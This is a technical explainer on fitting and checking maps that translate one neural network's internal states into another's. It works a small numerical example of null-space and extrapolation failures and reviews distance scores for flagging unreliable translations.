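# Detecting unreliable translations between two models' internal states

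## Translating a state from one model to another

A state is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes for one input. It may consist of activations from inside the model, or it may be an embedding, which some models produce as their output. Two separately trained models usually have quite different states for the same input. The vectors can differ in length, and even when they don't, the fifth number in one may be unrelated to the fifth number in the other. A translation map is a function that takes a state of one model, the source model, and estimates the state that another model, the target model, would have for the same input. People fit these maps on inputs that both models have processed. The map also returns a vector for any other input, but it may be impossible to tell from that vector whether it is close to the target model's actual state.

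Such maps are plausible because models that learn the same task have to learn some of the same relationships. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers, one that encodes a Persian cat in 512 numbers and another that uses 2,048. Much of the difference is accidental and comes from the architecture, the random starting weights and the path that training happened to take. But to do the task, both networks had to learn that cats belong nearer to dogs than to vehicles. If these shared relationships dominate, the two sets of states differ mainly in their coordinates, and a simple map can connect them.

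How well simple maps translate states between models varies a great deal. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted such maps between language models and found almost no match at early and middle layers. A match appeared only in the last one or two layers. Even there, decoding one model's translated states through another model's output layer gave coherent text only for some pairs, mainly those that split text into similar tokens.

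One current use of translation is to move probes between language models. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's states. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) applied one model's hallucination probe to another model's translated states, across 42 pairings of seven models. Another use is to pass states between agents. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated the intermediate results that one language model stores while reading a text, so that a different model could answer questions about the text without reading it.

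The idea of a map between two agents' internal descriptions is older than either use. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered how to redefine an agent's goal when the goal refers to the states of one world model (its ontology) and the agent then adopts a better one. De Blanc proposed looking for a pair of functions, one in each direction, that let each world model simulate the other. In the worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four locations, wants to be at the right end, and discovers that there are five locations. A simple search found functions that match the ends to the ends and send the middle location of the five to either of the two inner locations of the four, with a probability of about a half each. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end. De Blanc also noticed that translating a location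 to the other ontology and back nearly recovers it, but this is less true of the middle location, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. These functions depend only on the structure of the two world models, whereas current translation maps rely on examples.

### Anchors and the main kinds of map

Anchors are example inputs run through both models, and each one yields a pair of states. The source states form the rows of a matrix X, and the matching target states form the rows of a matrix Y. Fitting a map means finding a function that takes each row of X close to the corresponding row of Y.

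The usual choice is an affine map, which multiplies a state x by a matrix W and adds a fixed offset b, giving xW + b. Subtracting the anchors' average from each side first removes the offset, leaving only W. Ordinary least squares picks the W that minimises the total squared distance between XW and Y. This works badly when the anchors hardly vary in some direction, because least squares then divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any noise in that direction. This problem is common, and it arises in *CAST* (2026), which fits a linear map with far fewer pairs than its vectors have coordinates.

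Ridge regression is the standard remedy. It adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, so that large entries have to earn their place. The best W is then

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the user picks. (Gorbett and Jana used λ = 0.0001 with 4,000 training examples.) The effect of λ is easiest to see one direction at a time. Let σ measure how much the anchors vary along a given direction; technically it is a singular value of X. Ridge takes the least-squares answer for that direction and, as *CAST* spells out, scales it by

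σ² / (σ² + λ)

This factor is close to 1 in directions where the anchors vary a lot, so the penalty has little effect there. It is 0 in directions where the anchors do not vary, so the map discards any component a state has in those directions.

Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter and permits only rotations and reflections, so the map preserves all lengths and angles. In the solution Peter Schönemann published in 1966, the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the map directly as W = UVᵀ.

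In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on the error of translating states with an orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). The best such map has an average squared error of at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the number of coordinates and δ is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' dot products for the same pair of inputs, taken over all pairs. For states of length 1 with 512 coordinates and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.32, which permits a root-mean-square error of 0.57, more than half the length of a state. The bound applies only to the average over the states used to fit the map, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new state.

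In practice, a strict map such as Procrustes often does as well as a freer one, or better. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on one network's states and tested them on another's. On small photographs in 100 categories, the classifiers were right 76% of the time on states from the original network and 7% of the time on untranslated states from another. Translation raised accuracy from 7% to 71% with Procrustes, 62% with least squares, and 68% with an affine map fitted by gradient descent. The gap between maps was smaller in face recognition. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) matched faces between two recognition systems and ranked the right person first 0.6% of the time without translation, 98.5% with Procrustes, and 97.7% with ridge regression.

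A third approach avoids fitting a matrix. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each state by its similarities to the anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Here a₁ to aₖ are the anchors' states in the same model as x, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each model's list is computed from its own states for the anchors, and the two lists should then agree. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a model's whole state space leaves the list unchanged, but shifting the space does not. With 300 anchors, the average similarity between two independent sets of English word vectors rose from 0.01 in raw coordinates to 0.86 in relative ones. The lists belong to a third space common to both models, so any component that uses them has to be trained to take similarity lists as input.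 Maiorca and colleagues therefore went on to translate directly between the two models' spaces.

### Novel, wrong and unusable

A query is a new source state to be translated. The support is the region of source states where the anchor distribution has probability, which in practice is the region the anchors cover. The translation error is the distance between the translated state and the state the target model would have had for the same input. Measuring this error requires running the target model on that input, which the translation is usually meant to avoid. The error is therefore unknown when the translation is used, and indirect checks are needed. Silent divergence is a large translation error that no available check flags.

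People often confuse three questions: whether the query is novel (outside the support), whether its translation is wrong, and whether the target model can use the result.

A novel input does not always produce a wrong result. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make this case for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, and it also applies to maps between models. They brightened a standard set of photographs step by step, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step marks the point at which the photographs became a new kind of input. At the 80% step, a novelty alarm would reject four correct answers for every wrong one. It would also miss every error on ordinary photographs. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the goal should be to detect errors. Errors also depend on the particular model, so using a different classifier,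 or here a different map, changes which results are wrong but not which queries are novel.

Novelty has a trap of its own, because the support is a region of states and not of inputs. An input can be quite new and still produce a familiar state. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' states fell largely among those of the cats, since the network had never needed to tell the two apart. A distance score separated new pictures from old with an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

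A translated state can be very similar to the true state by a standard measure and still be unusable by the model that receives it. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from a small language model to a larger one and got translated states whose cosine similarity to the true ones averaged 0.97. When they replaced the larger model's own states with the translated ones while it answered questions, the share of answers containing the right phrase dropped from 8.8% to 0.3%. Correcting the length of the vectors raised it only to 0.8%. Inserting the model's own states by the same method changed nothing, so the method did not cause the drop. A similarity of 0.97 still leaves an error of nearly a quarter of the vector's length, which was far too large for the larger model to compute with the result.

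A translation can also work well for a task and still be wrong by the definition above. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, joined the front half of one network to the back half of another and trained the connecting map for success on the task. The combined network performs the task, but such maps tend to produce states unlike any that the target network produces by itself.

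### A small example

A small example illustrates the ideas above. Suppose source and target states each have three coordinates, and the two models' states have been identical on every input seen so far, so the true map is the identity. The anchors are (1,0,0), (−1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,−1,0), each paired with itself. All four are zero in the third coordinate.

Fit a ridge map with λ = 0.1. The matrix XᵀX is diagonal with entries 2, 2 and 0, and so is XᵀY. The formula therefore gives 2/2.1 = 0.952 for each of the first two coordinates and 0/0.1 = 0 for the third. The fitted map shrinks the first two coordinates slightly and deletes the third. (Procrustes would get the first two exactly right and leave the sign of the third undecided.)

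Query A is the source state (0.5, 0, 2). The identity still holds for it, so the true target state is also (0.5, 0, 2). The map returns (0.476, 0, 0), an error of about 2. The source state contained the third coordinate, but the anchors used to fit the map gave no information about how to translate it.

Query B is the source state (0.5, 0, 0), well within the area that the anchors cover. Its true target state is (0.5, 0, 2), because the target model represents a feature of the input that is absent from the source state. The map again returns (0.476, 0, 0), and the error is again about 2. This output is consistent with the anchors. An ordinary input could produce the same source state with a true target of (0.5, 0, 0), and no function of the source state can return both targets.

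Whether a translation counts as right depends on how much error the user can live with. With a tolerance of 0.25, say, and two ordinary queries for comparison, the example fills all four combinations of support and error:

| | Right translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the support | Source (0.5, 0, 0), true target the same; error 0.02 | Query B: source (0.5, 0, 0), true target (0.5, 0, 2); error 2.00 |
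| Outside the support | Source (3, 0, 0), true target the same; error 0.14 | Query A: source (0.5, 0, 2), true target the same; error 2.00 |

The state (3, 0, 0) lies three times as far out as any anchor, but its translation is still acceptable because the state lies along a direction that the anchors cover. Queries A and B have the same true target, translation and error, and differ only in their source states.

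## What happens to a translation away from the fitting data

Query A and the state (3, 0, 0) both lie outside the support, yet the map fails on one and does well on the other. The anchors constrain a map only in the directions along which they vary and over the distances they span. Maps that differ in other directions can fit the anchors equally well. At greater distances, the true relationship may depart from the fitted line.

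### Directions that the anchors leave open

Suppose W is a map fitted on the anchors X, and N is any matrix for which XN = 0. Adding N to the map changes nothing on the anchors:

X(W + N) = XW + XN = XW

So no test on the anchors can distinguish W from W + N. For a query x, their translations differ by xN, which is zero if x lies in the span of the anchors and can take any value otherwise.

In the small example, N has zeros in its first two rows and any three numbers a, b and c in its third. For the state (3, 0, 0), xN is zero, so all these maps agree. For Query A, which is (0.5, 0, 2), xN is (2a, 2b, 2c). For any target state, some choice of a, b and c sends Query A there without worsening the fit on the four anchors.

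The null space is the set of directions in source space along which the anchors do not vary. It is often large, because n anchors, once their average is subtracted, can vary in at most n − 1 directions. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted one of their maps on 600 maths problems. States in Qwen2.5-7B, one of their models, have 3,584 coordinates, so those problems leave at least 2,985 directions with no variation. More anchors of the same kind may not help much. Armstrong and colleagues estimated that the states for several thousand ordinary questions have only about 18 to 24 independent ways of varying locally.

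A fitting method still has to return a single map, so it sets the entries that the data don't determine by a rule unrelated to the target model. Ridge regression sets the third row of W to zero, because any other values would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the map also has an offset, the missing part of a query comes out as the average target state, so the translation of a strange query can look quite ordinary.

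Procrustes preserves lengths, so it either keeps the third coordinate or flips its sign. Query A becomes (0.5, 0, 2), which is correct, or (0.5, 0, −2), which is off by 4. An arbitrary detail of the software determines the sign. If there are two or more directions that the fitting data doesn't cover, any rotation among them fits the data equally well.

Real anchors usually vary a little in most directions, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If we add two anchors to the example, (0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, −0.1), again paired with themselves, σ² in the third direction becomes 0.02. Ridge with λ = 0.1 then keeps 0.02/0.12, or a sixth, of the third coordinate, and Query A's error falls only from 2 to 1.67. Ordinary least squares would translate Query A exactly if the target states contained no noise. But if noise moves the third coordinates of the two new targets to 0.15 and −0.15,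 least squares multiplies every third coordinate by 1.5 and sends Query A to (0.5, 0, 3). The discrepancy of 0.05 in the anchors grows to an error of 1 in the query because the query lies twenty times as far out in that direction.

### Curves that look straight on a narrow sample

The state (3, 0, 0) translated well only because the example assumes that the true map is the identity everywhere. Suppose instead that the true map cubes the first coordinate. Cubing leaves 1, −1 and 0 unchanged, so the original four anchor pairs stay the same, and so does every map fitted on them. But the true target of (3, 0, 0) is now (27, 0, 0), while the ridge map still returns (2.86, 0, 0).

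More anchors between −1 and 1 would reveal this curve, since it maps 0.5 to 0.125. But a gentler curve can go undetected however many anchors there are, if they all lie close together. Suppose the true map sends a coordinate t to t + 0.1t², and every anchor lies between −0.3 and 0.3. In that range the extra term is at most 0.009, which is easy to mistake for noise. At t = 3, ten times as far from zero, the term is 0.9, a hundred times as large.

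In word translation, where researchers had long fitted a single linear map from the word vectors of one language to those of another, a map can become much less accurate away from the words it was fitted on. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, fitted separate English-to-German maps on the words surrounding each of seven chosen words. The map fitted around "multivitamins" ranked the correct German word in its top ten for 68.2% of the words in its own neighbourhood. It scored 67.3% around "antibiotic", 59.2% around "disease" and 14.7% around "dinosaur". Maps fitted and tested in the same neighbourhood scored between 67% and 78%, so the distant words were not harder to translate. The trend with distance was strong but uneven. "Copenhagen" was the least similar of the seven to "multivitamins", but the score there was 31.2%, about twice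 that for "dinosaur". The drop was steeper from English to Portuguese, where the score of a map fitted around "clotting" fell from 85.2% in its own neighbourhood to 3.6% around the name "Gerardo".

Nakashole and Flauger also compared the fitted matrices, whose similarity fell from 0.59 for the nearest pair of neighbourhoods to between 0.14 and 0.20 for the distant ones. They took this as proof that the true map is curved, but this is weaker evidence than they suggest, because words in a narrow neighbourhood barely vary in some directions, and local fits would differ in those directions even if the true map were perfectly straight. The single linear map they fitted on all seven neighbourhoods together provides better evidence. It did worse in every neighbourhood than the map fitted there, scoring 63.2% against 77.1% around "dinosaur". From English to Swedish, however, the single map sometimes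 did slightly better than the local ones.

The states of current language models seem to be less curved, at least where there are plenty of anchors. Armstrong and colleagues fitted a separate linear map around each test prompt, using only the 25 to 400 most similar prompts, and these local maps predicted the target state less accurately than one map fitted on everything. With 800 to 1,600 neighbours, the local maps did as well as the single map or very slightly better. This is reassuring about queries that fall among the anchors, but it is weak evidence about queries farther out, because the test prompts were of the same kinds as the anchors.

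### When a translation is sure to exist

So far, we have assumed that a correct translation exists and asked whether the anchors identify it. Query B was different because its source state lacked something the target state contained. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's internal variable must be a function of another's.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent, a variable inside the agent's model that nobody observes directly. Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that the latent accounts for everything that links X₁ and X₂, so they are independent given the latent. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that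 it can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent with both properties is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is close to being a natural latent. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one portion give no information about the details of the other.

Bob's latent carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice's latent can be determined from either observation alone, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own link with X₂. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

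The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always gives the same result as the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the first batch's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

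For a translation map, the target model corresponds to Alice and the source model to Bob. The theorem requires both models to have the same predictive distribution, meaning that they assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Running both models on some anchors cannot establish this. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that a function exists, but the function need not be linear, and a fit on a limited sample may not find it. The theorem can therefore rule out the problem with Query B for some variables, but it doesn't prevent the problem with Query A.

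### How far a map carries between kinds of text

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, fitted maps between language models on 200 questions from one domain of reasoning and tested them on 100 questions from another. The maps failed across domains in both directions for all 20 pairs of models, and at all 16 combinations of layers tested for one of the pairs. They interpreted this as a property of the models, in which different kinds of reasoning have separate geometries.

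*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, by the same three researchers and two others, gives a simpler explanation. Armstrong and colleagues fitted ridge maps between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models, using prompts from nine domains, including maths problems, legal exam questions and programming tasks. They scored each map by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a map that does no better than always guessing the domain's average target state. Maps fitted on one domain averaged 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47, so one linear map could work for every domain when fitted on data from each.

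An R² of −1.94 looks worse than it is, because it compares the map with a domain average that the map never had. A useful comparison is a control map fitted on shuffled pairs, which can have learned little beyond the overall average target state. The control scored −1.44, with the advantage of prompts from all nine domains. By that standard, a map fitted on one domain is still useless on the others. A map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth, which is poor but clearly better than the control. Broad coverage therefore helps somewhat, even on a kind of prompt missing from the anchors.

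Armstrong and colleagues then tested whether tools built in one model still worked when the maps carried them to another. One tool was a sentiment probe, the difference between a model's average state for 50 positive film reviews and for 50 negative ones. Another was a correctness direction, which they built by averaging, over 50 questions, the difference between the state for the right answer and the mean state for the wrong ones. To answer a question, they picked the candidate answer whose state lay farthest along this direction. The questions came from ARC, a set on school science, and TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. They scored a carried correctness direction by recovery, which is its improvement in accuracy as a share of the improvement from the target model's own direction. Gemma-2-9B gets 64% of ARC questions right when it picks its most probable answer and 85%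 with its own correctness direction, so a carried direction that also reached 85% would have a recovery of 100%.

The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Correctness on ARC (recovery) | Correctness on TruthfulQA (recovery) | Sentiment (points above or below the target's own probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 maths problems (GSM8K) | −65% | 15% | −32.0 |
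| 5,400 general questions | 16% | 77% | −7.8 |
| General, plus 10 questions per set or 10 reviews | 43% | 90% | −4.1 |
| General, plus 25 | 65% | 93% | −4.0 |
| General, plus 50 | 77% | 95% | −1.7 |
| General, plus 100 | 83% | 97% | −1.3 |
| General, plus 200 questions per set or 256 reviews | 88% | 98% | +0.2 |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | −0.9 |

The extra prompts had no labels. For the correctness direction, they were questions followed by each candidate answer, with no indication of which was right. With only 10 extra questions, average recovery on ARC ranged from 14% to 65%, depending on which questions were drawn.

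The map fitted on GSM8K alone failed almost completely. The sentiment probe it translated was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the correctness direction made answers on ARC worse than using no direction. The extra prompts did not always have to come from the test's own dataset. Adding answers from two other question sets made up most of the shortfall on ARC, bringing recovery to 73%, and adding Yelp reviews instead of film reviews did the same for the sentiment probe. A refusal direction reached 88% with substitute prompts. On TruthfulQA, however, substitutes raised recovery only from 77% to 82%, compared with 98% using the test's own questions.

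The 16% recovered on ARC may be the most instructive result, because the general prompts already included 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contained only the questions, whereas the correctness direction works on states for a question followed by an answer. Having the right subject matter among the anchors was therefore not enough. A more flexible, curved map fitted on the same general questions recovered 27% on ARC and 74% on TruthfulQA, which is not much different from the linear map.

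Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a score that needs no labels. For a direction d in source space it is

c = ‖dS‖ / ‖d‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

and X holds the anchors with their average subtracted. Multiplying by S shrinks each part of d by the ridge factor σ²/(σ² + λ), so c is the fraction of d's length that survives. In the small example with its original four anchors, c is 0.95 for the first coordinate, 0 for the third, and 0.23 for the direction of Query A. They also proved that the expected angle θ between the carried tool and the target's own satisfies

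sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For the correctness direction on ARC, c averaged 0.31 with the GSM8K map, 0.58 with the general map and 0.83 with all the extra prompts. Even with κ = 1, a score of 0.58 allows the carried direction to be 55 degrees off.

Across all runs, the rank correlation between c and success was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. But when the fitting prompts stay the same, c mostly fails to predict which pairs of models will do well. The proof also assumes that one linear relationship holds for both the anchors and the states the tool uses, which the anchors alone cannot confirm. In this case, the evidence came later, when adding prompts of the right kind let a single linear map work for both.

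### Maps fitted on generic text

Gorbett and Jana got a milder result with embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained a classifier on the target model's embeddings, fitted a map on generic text from Wikipedia and film reviews, and then gave the classifier translated embeddings. These are the accuracies for three pairs of models:

| Task | Classifier on the target's own embeddings | Map fitted on generic text | Generic text plus 128 examples from the task |
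|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 92–93% | 71–86% | 88–89% |
| DBpedia (14 types of article subject) | 99% | 54–80% | 94–97% |
| TREC (6 types of question) | 95–97% | 58–66% | 81–87% |
| MNLI (3 relations between sentences) | 62–78% | 45–64% | 49–73% |

Random guessing on DBpedia gives 7% accuracy, so much of the translation is right even at 54%, though nearly half the texts end up in the wrong class. Maps fitted on DBpedia's own training texts lost at most 0.3 points, so the form of the map does not explain the errors. Unfamiliar subject matter cannot fully explain them either, since DBpedia's descriptions themselves come from Wikipedia.

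How much accuracy survives depends on both the pair of models and the task, so Gorbett and Jana's table only partly supports their conclusion that the relationship between two models' outputs is largely independent of the task. The pair that did best on DBpedia with generic text, at 79.6%, did worst on AG News, at 71.4%. On MNLI, one pair lost nothing, scoring 64.0% against 62.4% for the target's own embeddings, while another fell from 77.6% to 58.8%. Just 128 relevant anchors recovered most of the loss on DBpedia and about two thirds of it on TREC.

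Their finding that maps between language models work only in the last layers comes from a separate experiment. They fitted maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on about 1.55 million pairs of states, then passed the translated states to the target's output layer to answer exam questions. Accuracy was 0% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the models, and 70% or 58% at the last layer, depending on the direction of translation. Yet they report a residual of about 10⁻¹², or "machine epsilon", at every depth. This probably means that the computer solved the equations for W accurately, which it can do even when the map is bad. It can hardly mean that the maps predicted the target states perfectly, because a linear map with a few thousand inputs has far too little freedom to match 1.55 million pairs exactly.

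The 0% is also ambiguous because an output layer normally receives last-layer states, and the comparison has no baseline in which the target's own middle-layer states are passed to the output layer. Armstrong and colleagues successfully transferred both the sentiment probe and the correctness direction at layers three quarters of the way through their models. Middle-layer maps can evidently preserve some information, even if an output layer cannot decode the result.

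### One translator on tweets and medical records

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, a method that uses no anchors. It trains on a million passages for each of two embedding models, with no passage in common. It looks for a translation whose outputs collectively resemble the target model's real embeddings and preserve the relations between texts. The passages came from search questions and Wikipedia answers. On new text of the same sort, the translated embedding was closest to the correct target among 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

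Such training is unreliable for some pairs. In a separate test, Jha and colleagues repeated it from 15 random starting points for each of two model pairs, one related and one unrelated. Within a fixed training budget, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for the related pair, but only 3 of 15 did for the unrelated pair. The main results come from the best of several runs, so they show what the method can achieve rather than what a single run usually gives.

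Jha and colleagues also tested the translators on two kinds of text absent from training. On tweets, 19 of the 20 translators still found the right match at least 80% of the time, though among only 800 candidates. On medical records, again with 8,192 candidates, 11 of the 20 found it less than 30% of the time, and two of those only 1% of the time. For some related models, translation made matching less accurate. E5 and GTE are similar enough that untranslated E5 embeddings found the right GTE record 98% of the time, and translation reduced this to 60%.

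The average cosine similarity between translated and true embeddings barely fell when the translation failed. For the translator from Granite to GTE, it was 0.87 on familiar text and 0.85 on medical records, while the share of correct matches dropped from 95% to 8%. The records' embeddings are probably so similar that any vector near their average scores well. A comparison method that returned weighted averages of the true embeddings had a similarity of 0.92 for the same pair of models but matched almost no records correctly.

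On tweets, that Granite-to-GTE translator was right 95% of the time, the same as on familiar text. The Stella-to-GTE translator was right 100% of the time on familiar text, tweets and medical records. Unfamiliar text can therefore severely reduce accuracy or have no effect on it. An alarm that treated every unfamiliar text as an error would have rejected all of Stella's correct translations of medical records along with Granite's wrong ones.

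## Measuring distance from the anchors

The simplest warning sign is that a query lies far from the anchors. A distance check stores the anchors' source states, gives each query a score that grows with its distance from them, and flags any query whose score exceeds a threshold. The check uses only source states, so it doesn't require running the target model on the query.

The threshold should come from ordinary states. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, set theirs at the distance that 1% of their reference images exceeded. On 10,000 further images of the same kind, it raised false alarms for 1.3% to 1.6%, depending on the network. (Conformal p-values give such thresholds a formal guarantee.)

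### Four scores

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query q is from the anchors' average μ, relative to how much the anchors vary in each direction:

d(q)² = (q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ)

Here Σ is the anchors' covariance matrix. If the anchors don't vary at all in some direction, Σ has no inverse, and the usual remedy is to add a small constant. Leverage does this with the same λ as ridge regression:

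h(q) = qᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹q

A query's component of length t along a direction with singular value σ adds t²/(σ² + λ) to its leverage. When the anchors' average is zero, leverage is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of anchors, except for the added constant λ, so the two scores rank queries in almost the same order.

In the small example, XᵀX has diagonal entries 2, 2 and 0, and λ is 0.1. Every anchor has a leverage of 1/2.1 = 0.476. Query A, the source state (0.5, 0, 2), has a leverage of 0.25/2.1 + 4/0.1 = 40.1, nearly all of it from the third coordinate. Query B, the source state (0.5, 0, 0), has a leverage of 0.119.

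Leverage also measures how strongly noise in the anchors affects a translation. If the true map is linear, λ is zero, and the anchors' target states contain independent noise of size s, then the noise causes a typical error of s√h(q) in each coordinate of a least-squares translation. The same quantity is the spread of a Bayesian linear map. With the two extra anchors at (0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, −0.1), Query A has a leverage of about 200, so the typical error is about 14 times the noise.

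Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the query to its k-th closest anchor. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single stray anchor. The reason to expect a link with error is that nearby states usually have nearby translations. Suppose the true map f stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and the fitted map g by at most M. Then for any anchor a,

‖g(q) − f(q)‖ ≤ ‖g(a) − f(a)‖ + (L + M)‖q − a‖

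A small error at a close anchor therefore limits the error at the query. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023) proves a related bound for several models at once. If some reference point is close to the query in every model's space, the predictions built on those models cannot vary much. In practice L is unknown, and the bound above can be very loose. It allows an error of 4.07 for Query A, where the actual error is 2.00, and 3.95 for the state (3, 0, 0), where the actual error is 0.14. It doesn't apply to Query B at all, because no function f can return both of its possible targets.

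The fourth score is the share of the query that lies outside the anchors' main directions. If the columns of V are those directions, and the average has already been subtracted, the share is

s(q) = ‖q − VVᵀq‖² / ‖q‖²

It is 0.94 for Query A and 0 for Query B.

### A free check in relative coordinates

The relative representations of Moschella and colleagues replace a state with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors. A query unlike any anchor has no high entries in its list, so the list also serves as a distance check. Query A's list is (0.24, −0.24, 0, 0), whereas any state in the plane of the anchors has a similarity of at least 0.71 to one of them.

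The cosine ignores length, so (3, 0, 0) has exactly the same list as the anchor (1, 0, 0). The table compares the scores, taking as ordinary any state in the anchors' plane with a length of at most 1 and the same true target:

| State | Translation error | Leverage | Distance to nearest anchor | Share outside main directions | Highest cosine with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states | up to 0.05 | up to 0.476 | up to 1.00 | 0 | at least 0.71 |
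| (3, 0, 0) | 0.14 | 4.29 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Query A | 2.00 | 40.1 | 2.06 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Query B | 2.00 | 0.119 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

All four scores flag Query A. Nearest-neighbour distance is almost the same for Query A and (3, 0, 0) because it treats all directions alike. Leverage differs between the two by a factor of nine, but (3, 0, 0) is still well above the ordinary range. The last two scores don't flag (3, 0, 0), which is right if the true map is linear and badly wrong if it cubes the first coordinate. None of the scores flags Query B, and its leverage is lower than the anchors'.

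### Checking the translated state

A second check applies the same scores to the translated state, using the target model's own states, which the anchors already supply, as the reference. It tests whether the target model could have produced a state with that norm and direction.

Measuring distance from the anchors catches faults in the map that can appear even on ordinary queries. The easiest to catch is a translation with the wrong scale. Zhang and Xin's translated states had an average length of about 0.85, against 68.7 for the target model's own states. A less obvious fault arises when a map averages over several possibilities. Suppose the target model marks some feature with +2 or −2 in its third coordinate, equally often, and the source states contain no information about that feature. A map that minimises squared error returns 0 for that coordinate, a value the target model never produces.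 The source state is ordinary, but its translation is about 2 away from the nearest real target state. Mahalanobis distance would miss this fault because 0 is the coordinate's average value.

The target-side check cannot replace the source-side one. Ridge deletes the strange component of Query A, so the translation looks normal. Procrustes keeps that component, so the target-side check would flag the translation even when its sign is correct.

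A similar problem arises in interpretability research, where experimenters often replace part of a model's internal state and observe how the output changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that three common ways of doing this produce states unlike the model's natural ones. The paper calls such a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates computation that natural inputs never trigger. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) already checks for such departures by flagging any replaced state whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. It then uses the size of the effect on the output to judge whether the departure matters.

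Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well distance identifies the pernicious cases. They planted artificial pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test, so Liu and Chen could tell which replacements depended on them. Among replacements that produced the intended answer, nearest-neighbour distance identified those that used a planted pathway with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 on a pronoun task. These replacements were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others. The AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance never exceeded 0.62 on any task. For Mahalanobis distance, it ranged from 0.32 in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B to 0.82 in one with GPT-2.

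Liu and Chen got better results from a check on later layers, which forced the units there back into their normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each unit stayed within range and only the combination was unusual. The replaced states all came from within a single model, so these figures don't apply directly to translation. They are still a good reason not to assume that a target model will use a translated state properly just because it looks native.

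### Thresholds in many dimensions

Treating a query as novel when it lies outside the anchors' convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, seems intuitive with three coordinates but can mislead with thousands. If there are no more anchors than coordinates, the hull is flat, and practically every new state lies outside it.

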